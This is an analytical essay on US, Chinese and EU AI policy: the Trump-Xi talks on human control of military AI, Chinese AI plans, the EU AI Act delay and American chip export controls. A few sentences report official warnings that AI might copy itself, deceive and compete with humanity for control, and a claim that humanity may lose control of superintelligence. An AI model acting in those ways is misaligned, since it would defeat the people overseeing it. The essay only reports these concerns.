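Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that a human should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in the written statements after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government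 has explained how the understanding would work or how compliance would be checked. Reports from Shenzhen describe the leaders' conversation but do not describe a formal session of the dialogue planned for November.

Xi and Trump may not have meant the same thing. Xi told Trump that AI must remain "under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but Bessent's version covered only military decisions. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of American, European and Chinese policy, concludes that governments turn similar talk of AI threats into different measures, because each interprets the threats through its own institutions.

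The US and China continued to compete throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that keeping a human involved had "nothing to do with competition". In Shenzhen, Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

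The talks were not a successful macrosecuritisation, because neither country accepted a limit on how fast it builds AI, and a communication channel is the kind of precaution that follows from framing AI as a risk. But the talks count against the strongest version of the pessimists' case, because Trump agreed to them while insisting that America must stay ahead.

Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, told the press before the Shenzhen meeting that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks, though Chan thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Boudreaux and colleagues think a serious agreement will have to wait until the great powers share an understanding of what makes AI stable and see a benefit in mutual restraint. A shrinking American lead might therefore make Trump less willing to talk but give both countries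 more reason to accept real limits.

Some people have changed how they talk about the danger. Alexandr Wang, whose newspaper advertisement had urged Trump to win the "AI War", was Meta's chief AI officer when he wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House, shared his essay and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. A ban would be drastic, but Congress could pass it through ordinary legislation. Her post is a securitising move on humanity's behalf, but it does not show that other legislators accept that move.

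Other governments have tried to start cooperating without the two leading powers, the United States and China, which on Sears's account would have to agree. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Neither the United States nor China signed. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

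## Whether China and the European Union see AI as a race or a threat

The American argument for racing rests partly on the claim that Chinese leaders are trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate other countries. If that is true, holding back could endanger the United States. But if they mainly want AI in factories, hospitals and government offices, an American rush to build superintelligence might provoke the race that its supporters fear. Both sides can find support in the AI plans that China's government publishes.

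### What the Chinese plans call for

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from July 2017, according to Transformer. That month the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Council calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and wants China to build a first-mover advantage. The plan aimed for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The 2030 goal fits race framing because only one country can be the primary centre.

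Most of the plan's other goals don't require anyone to lose. The Council wanted China's core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion in 2030, which could happen while American companies grew too. It hoped AI would help with an ageing population and pollution. It also wanted officials to use AI to track changes in group psychology to help maintain social stability. The plan mentions national security repeatedly, but the Council gave companies the main say in which technology to pursue.

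In August 2025 the State Council followed this with the "AI+" initiative, which covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, governance and international cooperation. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by CSET, sets targets of 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but does not define how to measure penetration. The Council also wanted breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, and more use of AI in national security. It put the country's economic planning agency in charge of coordination and did not mention general AI.

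The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, is more combative. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the previous plan. He also found military metaphors such as "storm heavily fortified positions", and said the plan had much in common with the US AI Action Plan, although China gives the state a far larger role. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society noted in the same forum that China drafted the previous plan before the US imposed sweeping chip controls. The new plan puts much more weight on removing bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies, which suggests that at least some of the tougher language is a reaction to American policy.

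The plan also mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), and Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes it as the first consequential national policy document to do so. But the draft promised only to "explore development paths" of AGI, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Transformer translates the Chinese term more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than "artificial general intelligence". According to the German Marshall Fund's *China’s Next Technology Push*, Beijing's priority in the plan is to spread practical applications across the economy.

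Beijing made a much firmer commitment on chips and other core technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights its pledge to use "extraordinary measures". These include prizes, subsidies paid after a project succeeds and special assignments for scientists. They involve unusual effort and spending but don't suspend any ordinary rules, whereas securitisation, under the Copenhagen definition, would. That definition is awkward to apply here anyway, because the Chinese leadership faces few rules of debate or disclosure that it would need an emergency to bypass.

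### The evidence that China is racing

The Chinese government may not follow its published plans, so what it and Chinese companies do also matters. The leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think China isn't obviously racing, but cite a news report about such statements as a contrast to their view. These statements show that some Chinese companies share the ambition of American ones, but not that the state has adopted it.

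The companies have far less money than their ambitions require. Transformer reports that Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Critics of race framing treat this as evidence that China isn't racing, but it could equally mean that China can't afford to. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that staking everything on ever more computing power would make little sense for laboratories short of chips and capital. If so, their restraint might end once they could buy enough chips, and their current behaviour can't show whether it would.

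There is better evidence of military competition. The 2017 plan called for "civil-military integration", in which the army and civilian bodies share research and resources. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new five-year plan prioritises the armed forces' move towards "intelligentised" warfare, which uses more AI and autonomous systems. Beijing therefore wants more from AI than economic growth. But using AI to guide drones and sort intelligence doesn't require anything close to superintelligence, and the Pentagon is pursuing many of the same uses.

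State finance is also growing, though little of it is clearly for AGI. Triolo wrote that some large Chinese banks were aiming for about 30% growth in lending to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, but that total covers every kind of technology.

The most useful sign might be a state effort to centralise computing power, which Transformer looked for and did not find. Beijing is building a national computing network, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explained in the DigiChina forum that its purpose is to send work to underused data centres. This makes scattered machines more productive rather than assembling one enormous cluster. However, the new plan raises the possibility of building "ultra-large" clusters, which a state project could use.

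The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or that Washington might detain them. A government racing to superintelligence would do this, but so might one that wanted to protect valuable commercial knowledge or feared a repeat of 2018, when Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at America's request.

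The plainest race language from a senior official came in September 2026, when Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, presented AI as the main battleground of the country's rivalry with the United States, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026). His framing may reflect his role, since he runs an intelligence service that deals with foreign rivals. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

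The best Chinese models are a few months behind the best American ones. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian summary of an essay in Foreign Policy, gives this estimate for Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, citing the research group Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The gap is weak evidence of China's intentions, because a country could stay a few months behind whether it was trying to overtake and failing or was content to follow at lower cost.

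The gap doesn't seem to settle the argument in Washington either. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian described asking people there how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead, which makes the question urgent for anyone who wants to use that lead for safety. Qian thinks many Americans keep expecting China to catch up because they mistake its ambitions for achievements and assume a few striking examples represent the whole industry.

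This evidence suggests that China is competing hard for industrial strength, military power and independence from American suppliers. It gives much less support to the claim that the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence. The American argument for denying China chips because of what its army could do with them depends only on the first claim, but the argument for dropping safety rules because China is about to reach superintelligence depends on the second.

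### How China's leaders use the language of danger

Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that the central government had securitised AI to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Old anxieties about technological weakness, growing tension with other great powers and the Communist Party's concern for its own security made this easier. The audience has an unusual role in Zeng's account, because China's leaders don't need voters or an independent legislature to authorise their AI policy but do need provincial officials to spend money on it and companies to build things. Zeng also warned that this use of security language could undermine Beijing's own aims for AI. It might, for example, alarm foreign governments.

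Officials have since described several dangers. Chen's article listed threats to Communist Party rule, especially if foreign adversaries exploited AI, so the referent object was the regime. In its 2025 safety framework, China's internet regulator treated humanity as the referent object, warning that AI might make sudden leaps in intelligence, copy itself and end up "competing with humanity for control". The 2026 version adds that AI is increasingly capable of deception.

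Xi Jinping has both used security language about AI and objected to it. In a July 2026 speech, he said that AI must always remain under human control, then called for joint opposition to "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint took as a criticism of American chip controls. Two months later, his state security minister called AI a battleground.

The measures accompanying these warnings look more like risk management than emergency action. In October 2026 the Party leadership and the State Council issued guidelines calling for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. According to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*, the guidelines set a direction and leave the detailed rules to government agencies. The AI+ document had included the same call 14 months earlier, so progress may have been slow. The 2026 guidelines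 promote wider use of AI as well. Chinese officials also count politically sensitive content as a safety problem, so a strict safety regime in China may do little about loss of control over AI.

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint's reporters that an existential threat seemed distant, partly because their models still trailed American ones. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, found a similar attitude among 1,028 students at Beijing's two most prestigious universities. Only 17.3% agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, but 85.3% wanted the government to regulate it, and 60.7% doubted that it would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The students had to give their WeChat account names to be paid, so some may have been cautious about contradicting official policy. The survey also dates from April 2024, long before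 Chinese models came as close to the frontier as they are now.

### What "safety" means in three sets of documents

*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, by Ruiyi Guo and Bodong Zhang, offers a reason why governments that all talk about AI safety regulate AI differently. Guo and Zhang compared official EU, US and Chinese documents from 2023 to 2025, but they name only three: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

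Their method, semantic network analysis, maps which terms appear near each other. A computer program moves a window of 15 words through each document and records which terms fall inside it together. It then compares the number of shared windows with what chance would produce:

score = log₂[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂P(x,y)

P(x) and P(y) are the shares of windows that contain each term, and P(x,y) is the share that contains both. The score is 0 if two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if neither appears without the other. Suppose "safety" appears in 100 of 1,000 windows, "health" in 50 and both in 25. By chance, both would appear in five windows, so they appear together five times as often as expected, and the score is 2.32 ÷ 5.32, or about 0.44.

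The program links terms with high enough scores into a network. Guo and Zhang then looked for the terms with the most links and for those linked to other influential terms. They took these terms as a sign of how each government exercises control.

| | Term with the most links | Closest terms to "safety" | Most influential terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | High risk | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body |
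| **United States** | Risk | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
| **China** | *Anquan* (safety or security) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

In one interpretation, the EU treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale. "High risk" is a legal category in the EU, closely linked to fundamental rights, and it triggers inspections and paperwork. American officials try to reduce risk separately in each field where people use AI, and they treat safety as a matter of good engineering. China's government treats AI as a service that must not disturb social order.

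The European result is the most solid, because "health" falls in 975 windows and 715 of them also contain "safety". The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall in 15 windows, which is the count for a word that appears once if the window moves one word at a time. "Safety" is in 14 of the windows for "robustness" and 12 of those for "reliability", so all three words probably come from one passage, perhaps a single list. "Finance" appears only six times in the American documents but still ranks among the most influential terms.

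The Chinese result has a different problem, because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", as CSET's translator points out in a note to the AI+ document. The Chinese state may well merge the two, as Guo and Zhang infer from the word's links to both technical and political matters, but a Chinese official who wanted to keep them apart would still have to use the same word. "Risk" is also missing from Guo and Zhang's list of leading Chinese terms, which is odd because the AI+ document refers to risk repeatedly.

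None of this shows whether a government sees AI as a race. The most frequent American term is "automated system", and neither "China" nor "competition" is among the leading terms, which suggests that the collection leans towards documents on civil rights and consumer protection. A collection built around Trump's Action Plan would probably look very different. Guo and Zhang warn that policy documents may not match what officials do.

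Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under one name, so goodwill alone can't align their rules. That is too strong, since Trump and Xi could agree to set up a channel for AI incidents without first agreeing on what safety means. But somebody will have to decide what counts as an "incident", and the two governments may run into the kind of trouble Guo and Zhang predict.

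### Security in European market rules

The EU has few powers over defence but many over trade and products. Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argued that security concerns were entering those market rules. Commercial technology can also serve security purposes, as when governments used a payments network to punish Russia and Iran. AI is especially likely to be treated as a security matter because it has so many uses and its future is so uncertain. Officials also depend on technology companies to tell them what AI can do, so companies can persuade them to accept unnecessary products or rules.

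The European Commission, the EU's executive, left military AI out of its 2021 proposal for the AI Act. Writing in 2022, while European legislators were still debating the act, Mügge thought security concerns had entered EU AI policy anyway, through exceptions that let police use facial recognition in public and through pressure to join an American-led alliance against China. Such an alliance would bring European and American rules closer together and leave less room for the EU's own approach, but he considered the outcome undecided.

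Mügge uses "securitisation" loosely, to mean any shift towards governing something as a security matter, even if no emergency or extraordinary measure follows. His evidence could therefore support his own claim without meeting the Copenhagen School's definition.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion mostly reflects the EU's treaties, which leave national security to member states, rather than a security exception to ordinary law. The exceptions for police are better evidence for Mügge's argument, because lawmakers weighed privacy against security when writing them. These exceptions let police use live facial recognition in public for certain purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack or finding a missing person, usually with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority.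 The rest of the Act is mainly an example of risk framing, with stricter duties for more dangerous uses.

### Did the race delay the AI Act?

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package called the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone part of the Act. Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring were due to apply from August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The Commission wanted to tie both start dates to the availability of technical standards, with final deadlines of December 2027 and August 2028. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to make these deadlines the fixed start dates, which would delay the first group of rules by 16 months and the second by 12.

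The Commission's main explanation for the delay was that the standards were late and some countries had not yet named their regulators, so companies would have had to follow rules without knowing how to comply. Its original plan for the delay fits that explanation well, because the rules would have started earlier if the standards had been ready.

The late standards don't fully explain the Commission's proposals. The standards were already behind schedule in July 2025, when dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause and a Commission spokesman ruled one out. Four months later the Commission proposed a delay. By then it had made competitiveness a central aim, following a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, which warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation. Other parts of the package were unrelated to the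 missing standards, such as extending relief for small companies to somewhat larger ones and easing the duty on companies to train staff in AI.

Concern about competitiveness therefore probably contributed to the delay, but it is not the same as race framing. The Commission wanted to reduce costs for European companies and did not claim that Europe's survival depended on beating China to a particular technology. It weighed the timetable against other priorities, as is normal in ordinary politics.

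The rules the Commission chose to postpone are also evidence that its motive was not a race to superintelligence. A government in such a race would first ease the rules on companies building the most capable models. The Commission instead delayed rules for software that screens job applicants and kept the EU's duties for general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025.

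## Whether threat framing produced the controls on chip exports

American officials have cited the danger from China both when they tightened chip controls and when they loosened them. Between October 2022 and January 2026 they stopped sales of the best AI chips to China, extended the ban to weaker chips, and planned and then abandoned limits for most of the world. They blocked a chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, let Nvidia sell it again in exchange for a share of the revenue, and then approved a chip more than six times as powerful. Threat framing could explain the early decisions, but it could explain the later loosening only if officials had come to think China less dangerous, and there is little sign that they had.

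### The rules of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the first broad controls on AI chips. Officials wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. They mentioned China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, but gave military use and surveillance as their reasons for the controls. This threat framing is mild, since they cited harm to American security and foreign policy interests and did not suggest that the United States' survival was in danger.

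A chip needed a licence if it passed both of two limits. The first was on processing performance, which the bureau calculated by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. Nvidia's A100 could do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The second limit was on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and was set at 600 gigabytes a second. AI developers and weapons laboratories both run their largest jobs on thousands of connected chips, so this limit separated chips for supercomputers from chips for video games.

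The controls on chip factories were broader. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), they also covered Chinese factories making fairly advanced memory and storage chips, which go into phones and laptops as well as weapons. That breadth fits the bureau's argument that it could no longer separate military from civilian production. It also fits a plan to hold back China's whole chip industry.

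One legal route for controlling the factory equipment would have required a public comment period. Officials skipped the comment period, citing an "urgent need" to counter China. When some companies objected, officials replied in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. They added that the bureau had long issued most of its rules without proposing them first. The urgency may have been real, but the bureau was following its routine procedure, which the 2018 export control law allows.

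### Who wanted the 2022 rules

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, gave the best-known statement of the policy in a speech on 16 September 2022. He said the United States had once tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. The rules came out three weeks later, but the timing alone does not show that the speech caused them.

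But the government had already written to Nvidia and AMD in late August, telling them to stop selling their best AI chips to China without a licence. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, had told Congress in July that he was reviewing controls on China. The speech therefore explained a policy already well under way and could not have persuaded the officials who sent the letters.

The ideas seem to have reached the government largely through appointments. Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and served on the National Security Commission on AI, joined Biden's White House in 2021. So did Saif Khan, who had written papers at the centre on using chip controls to keep China dependent on democracies. Transformer also credits the centre and RAND with shaping the policy. Perhaps a few dozen officials had to accept the threat claim, and some had been making it themselves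 for years. This could be a successful securitisation inside the executive branch, or Biden may simply have hired people who already agreed.

Conviction about China is the most likely cause of the 2022 controls. Commercial interest explains them poorly, since Congress did not vote on the rules and Nvidia, which said about $400 million of sales in one quarter was at risk, had every reason to oppose them. It is less clear whether the conviction was about military threat or the race. The legal text relied on weapons and surveillance, which are strong grounds under export law, while Sullivan talked about a lead. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, denied that the aim was to decouple from China's economy, but some analysts did not believe her. The internal papers that could settle the matter are not public.

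### Telling civilian buyers from military ones

American officials worried about American computers reaching the Chinese army long before anyone thought of AI as a race. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) traces American controls on China back to the Korean War. Kot argues that since the 1990s the controls have depended on *distinguishability*, which is how easily American officials can separate China's civilian companies from its state and army.

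In the 1980s this hardly mattered, because the United States sold China torpedoes and artillery radar to strengthen it against the Soviet Union. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 ended arms sales, officials tried to keep trading with Chinese civilians without supplying the army. From 1996, for example, civilian buyers in China could import computers more than three times as powerful as those military buyers could import before either needed a licence. In 2020 about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved dual-use technology subject to controls, and 97.9% of it went without a licence.

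Sorting buyers in this way works only if officials trust the labels. Xi Jinping's policy of "military-civil fusion", which brings private companies into military work, made the labels harder to trust. By Kot's count, the number of Chinese names on the Entity List for supplying the military rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. On this account, the US government stopped checking companies one by one in October 2022 and restricted chip exports to China as a whole.

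The official text supports this explanation. In 2022 the bureau wrote that military-civil fusion made it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses, and that this weakened its existing controls. The Entity List counts are weaker evidence, because they record the reasons officials published. "Military modernisation" is a useful legal ground even when officials have other reasons for a listing, and Kot notes that pressure in trade talks influenced the listing of Huawei in 2019. Kot also considers whether distinguishability might be a by-product of a wider distrust of China.

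A bigger difficulty is that, in the seven months after Kot finished the thesis in May 2025, the United States approved exports of much better chips to China, though nothing suggests that Chinese companies had become more independent of the army. Distinguishability helps explain why controls on particular buyers became controls on a country, but not why the government then relaxed them.

The history also makes any speech less important in explaining the controls. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, discusses research by John Krige and Mario Daniels that traces the American system to the 1940s. By 2022 the bureau had a statute, a list of controlled goods and a licensing staff, all based on the idea that security comes from keeping technology away from adversaries. This supports the Paris School's view that security policy can operate through routine.

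### The 2023 revision and the diffusion rule

Nvidia answered the 2022 rules with the A800, which it could legally sell in China. The chip had the A100's processing performance but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), it dropped the data-exchange limit, so that a processing-performance score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the controls. It also added a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, to stop companies from selling several small chips in place of one large one. Raimondo gave military-civil fusion as the threat and evasion as the reason for acting again.

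Accounts differ on how many countries the revision covered. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) counts 43 countries that now needed licences, while the bureau's announcement mentions 22. The smaller group consists of countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and officials presumed they would refuse licences for these. They presumed approval for the rest, where they mainly wanted to see whether chips were passing through on the way to China. Gaming chips faced looser rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that a chip not meant for data centres could score 4,800 or more and still qualify for export after the seller notified the government.

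These decisions fit the stated threat fairly well. The bureau changed the limits after a company found a way around them, against that company's interests, and made exceptions for products with less military value.

The diffusion rule of January 2025 had more mixed purposes. It required a licence to export AI chips almost anywhere, with easier terms for 18 close allies, and capped sales to many countries. A typical cap was 790 million points of processing performance through 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded when the rule came out, the chip policy consultant Jimmy Goodrich said the Biden administration wanted to keep AI leadership in the United States and to stop chips from being diverted to China. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, pointed out that Chinese companies were renting advanced chips from data centres abroad, especially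 in Malaysia.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, saying the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies and offend the countries in the second tier. The same day, officials warned that using Huawei's AI chips could break American law. The Commerce Department gave up only the diffusion rule, and Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the existing controls on China stayed in place. Some accounts nonetheless treat the announcement as the end of Biden's chip controls. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the department as rescinding Biden's restrictions and later blocking the H20, a Chinese-market chip, but the department had already blocked the H20 in April.

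### Two reversals

Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 limits. It scored 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which lesser restrictions began, but it could move data to and from memory very quickly, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any chip that matched its memory or data-exchange speed, and Nvidia wrote off $5.5 billion. The administration's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

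In July the government promised to approve the sales after all. Huang had met Trump the week before, and Washington and Beijing were in a trade truce in which China agreed to sell more rare-earth minerals. Trump's team had insisted that the H20 was not part of the trade talks. Hawkins (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, then called the restriction "a negotiating chip that we used in Geneva and in London". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave a different reason, saying the United States should sell enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales.

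Beijing won a similar concession that autumn. The bureau had extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by those on its lists. K&L Gates' *White House Announces One-Year Suspension Of BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) reports that the bureau suspended this rule for a year from 10 November as part of the trade negotiations.

In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the United States. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that the administration argued the chips on offer were generations behind the latest technology. At the time the H200 was one generation behind Blackwell, the best Nvidia was selling, and far above every limit the bureau had set for China.

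| Chip | Score | US policy on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Restricted since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Allowed in 2022, restricted in 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Blocked in April 2025, allowed again in July |
| H200 | About 15,800 | Approved for some buyers since December 2025 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Not allowed |

The bureau wrote the H200 decision into a rule in January 2026. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that, to get a licence, a seller had to show that the export would not leave American customers short, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. These are security conditions, but the technical limits seem to describe two particular products. A chip qualified if it had a score below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500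 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip in the deal, scores about 20,900 and has a memory speed of 6,000.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the administration used the testing requirement to collect its 25% as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, entered the United States on their way to China. The 2018 law also bars the government from charging fees for export licences, which is one reason lawyers questioned the earlier 15% arrangement. Securitisation theory predicts that officials will bend normal rules to guard against a threat, but in 2025 the administration bent them most when it was allowing sales.

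### The defence bill in 2025

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so legislators try to attach measures to it that might never get a vote alone. In 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed one such measure, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before selling to China. The Senate included it in its version of the bill that October.

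Supporters of GAIN AI could use plenty of race and threat language. When six senators from both parties introduced a separate chip bill on 4 December, Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, said the United States led "the AI race with communist China" largely because of its computing power. The day before, Huang had been in Washington to meet Trump and Republican senators, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). A few days later, negotiators left GAIN AI out of the final defence bill. Nvidia had led the lobbying against it with support from the White House, and Banks later said the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

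### The defence bill in 2026

A year later, three chip bills had survived the same negotiations. The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs* describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-level chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and try to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely.
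- The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to track the location of exported AI chips or monitor stocks of them.
- The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chip-making machines, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying American controls to foreign companies.

House and Senate leaders had approved all three bills, and on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the bills needed. At that point Congress still had to publish and pass the final defence bill, and Trump had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three bills will probably become law.

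Scott approved the bills shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, so his statement about a race the country must not lose did not win their inclusion. As a committee chairman whose consent the bills needed, he was part of the audience that mattered.

Many of his colleagues had too. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025 in response to the H200 decision. He said it would keep advanced chips from "Chinese commie spies", according to Ripon Advance's *House Foreign Affairs Committee passes Mast’s AI OVERWATCH Act*. On 21 January his committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 despite White House opposition, as Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported. The committee passed the Chip Security Act in March and the MATCH Act in April, months before the Nvidia scandal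 began at the end of October.

Despite this early support, the House passed its defence bill on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206, without comparable chip provisions, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). For most of 2026, then, threat language and a large majority on the relevant committee were not enough to make the bills law.

### What had changed by December

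Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) give the sequence of events in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On 29 October, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and the Commerce Department issued a new chip rule on 16 November. Mast released licensing records on 19 November, and Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November after Trump lobbied its board. Jensen Huang says he never believed Alice Huang was a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

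The scandal hurt Nvidia, which had defeated the GAIN AI Act. Huang spent nearly 12 hours with House members on 1 December and accepted that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee. Nvidia's general counsel testified the next day. KIOS reported that Mast said afterwards that the company had probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips. Nvidia announced that week that cloud companies abroad would have to run software that tracks its chips. It had belonged to an industry group that called chip tracking untested and possibly unworkable.

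The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* notes that most Republicans had stayed quiet about the H200 sales. But in November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and Senate Majority Leader John Thune called new limits highly probable. The election gave them a reason to hurry, because Democrats would take over in January and could write stricter terms. They would have faced the same deadline without the scandal, though, and it is hard to say whether they would then have acted on chips.

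Critics could cite licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, about a quarter of the 3.4 million the companies had asked for. None of the chips had shipped by May, so the approvals were less serious than the figure suggests. Press accounts also blurred which companies were already on the Pentagon's list of firms it links to China's military when they received approval. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, found that Tencent was on the list when it received permission to buy 150,000 chips. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were formally added only in June, after their approvals. The records probably strengthened opinions more than they changed them, because Mast had been warning about sales to Alibaba and Tencent since January.

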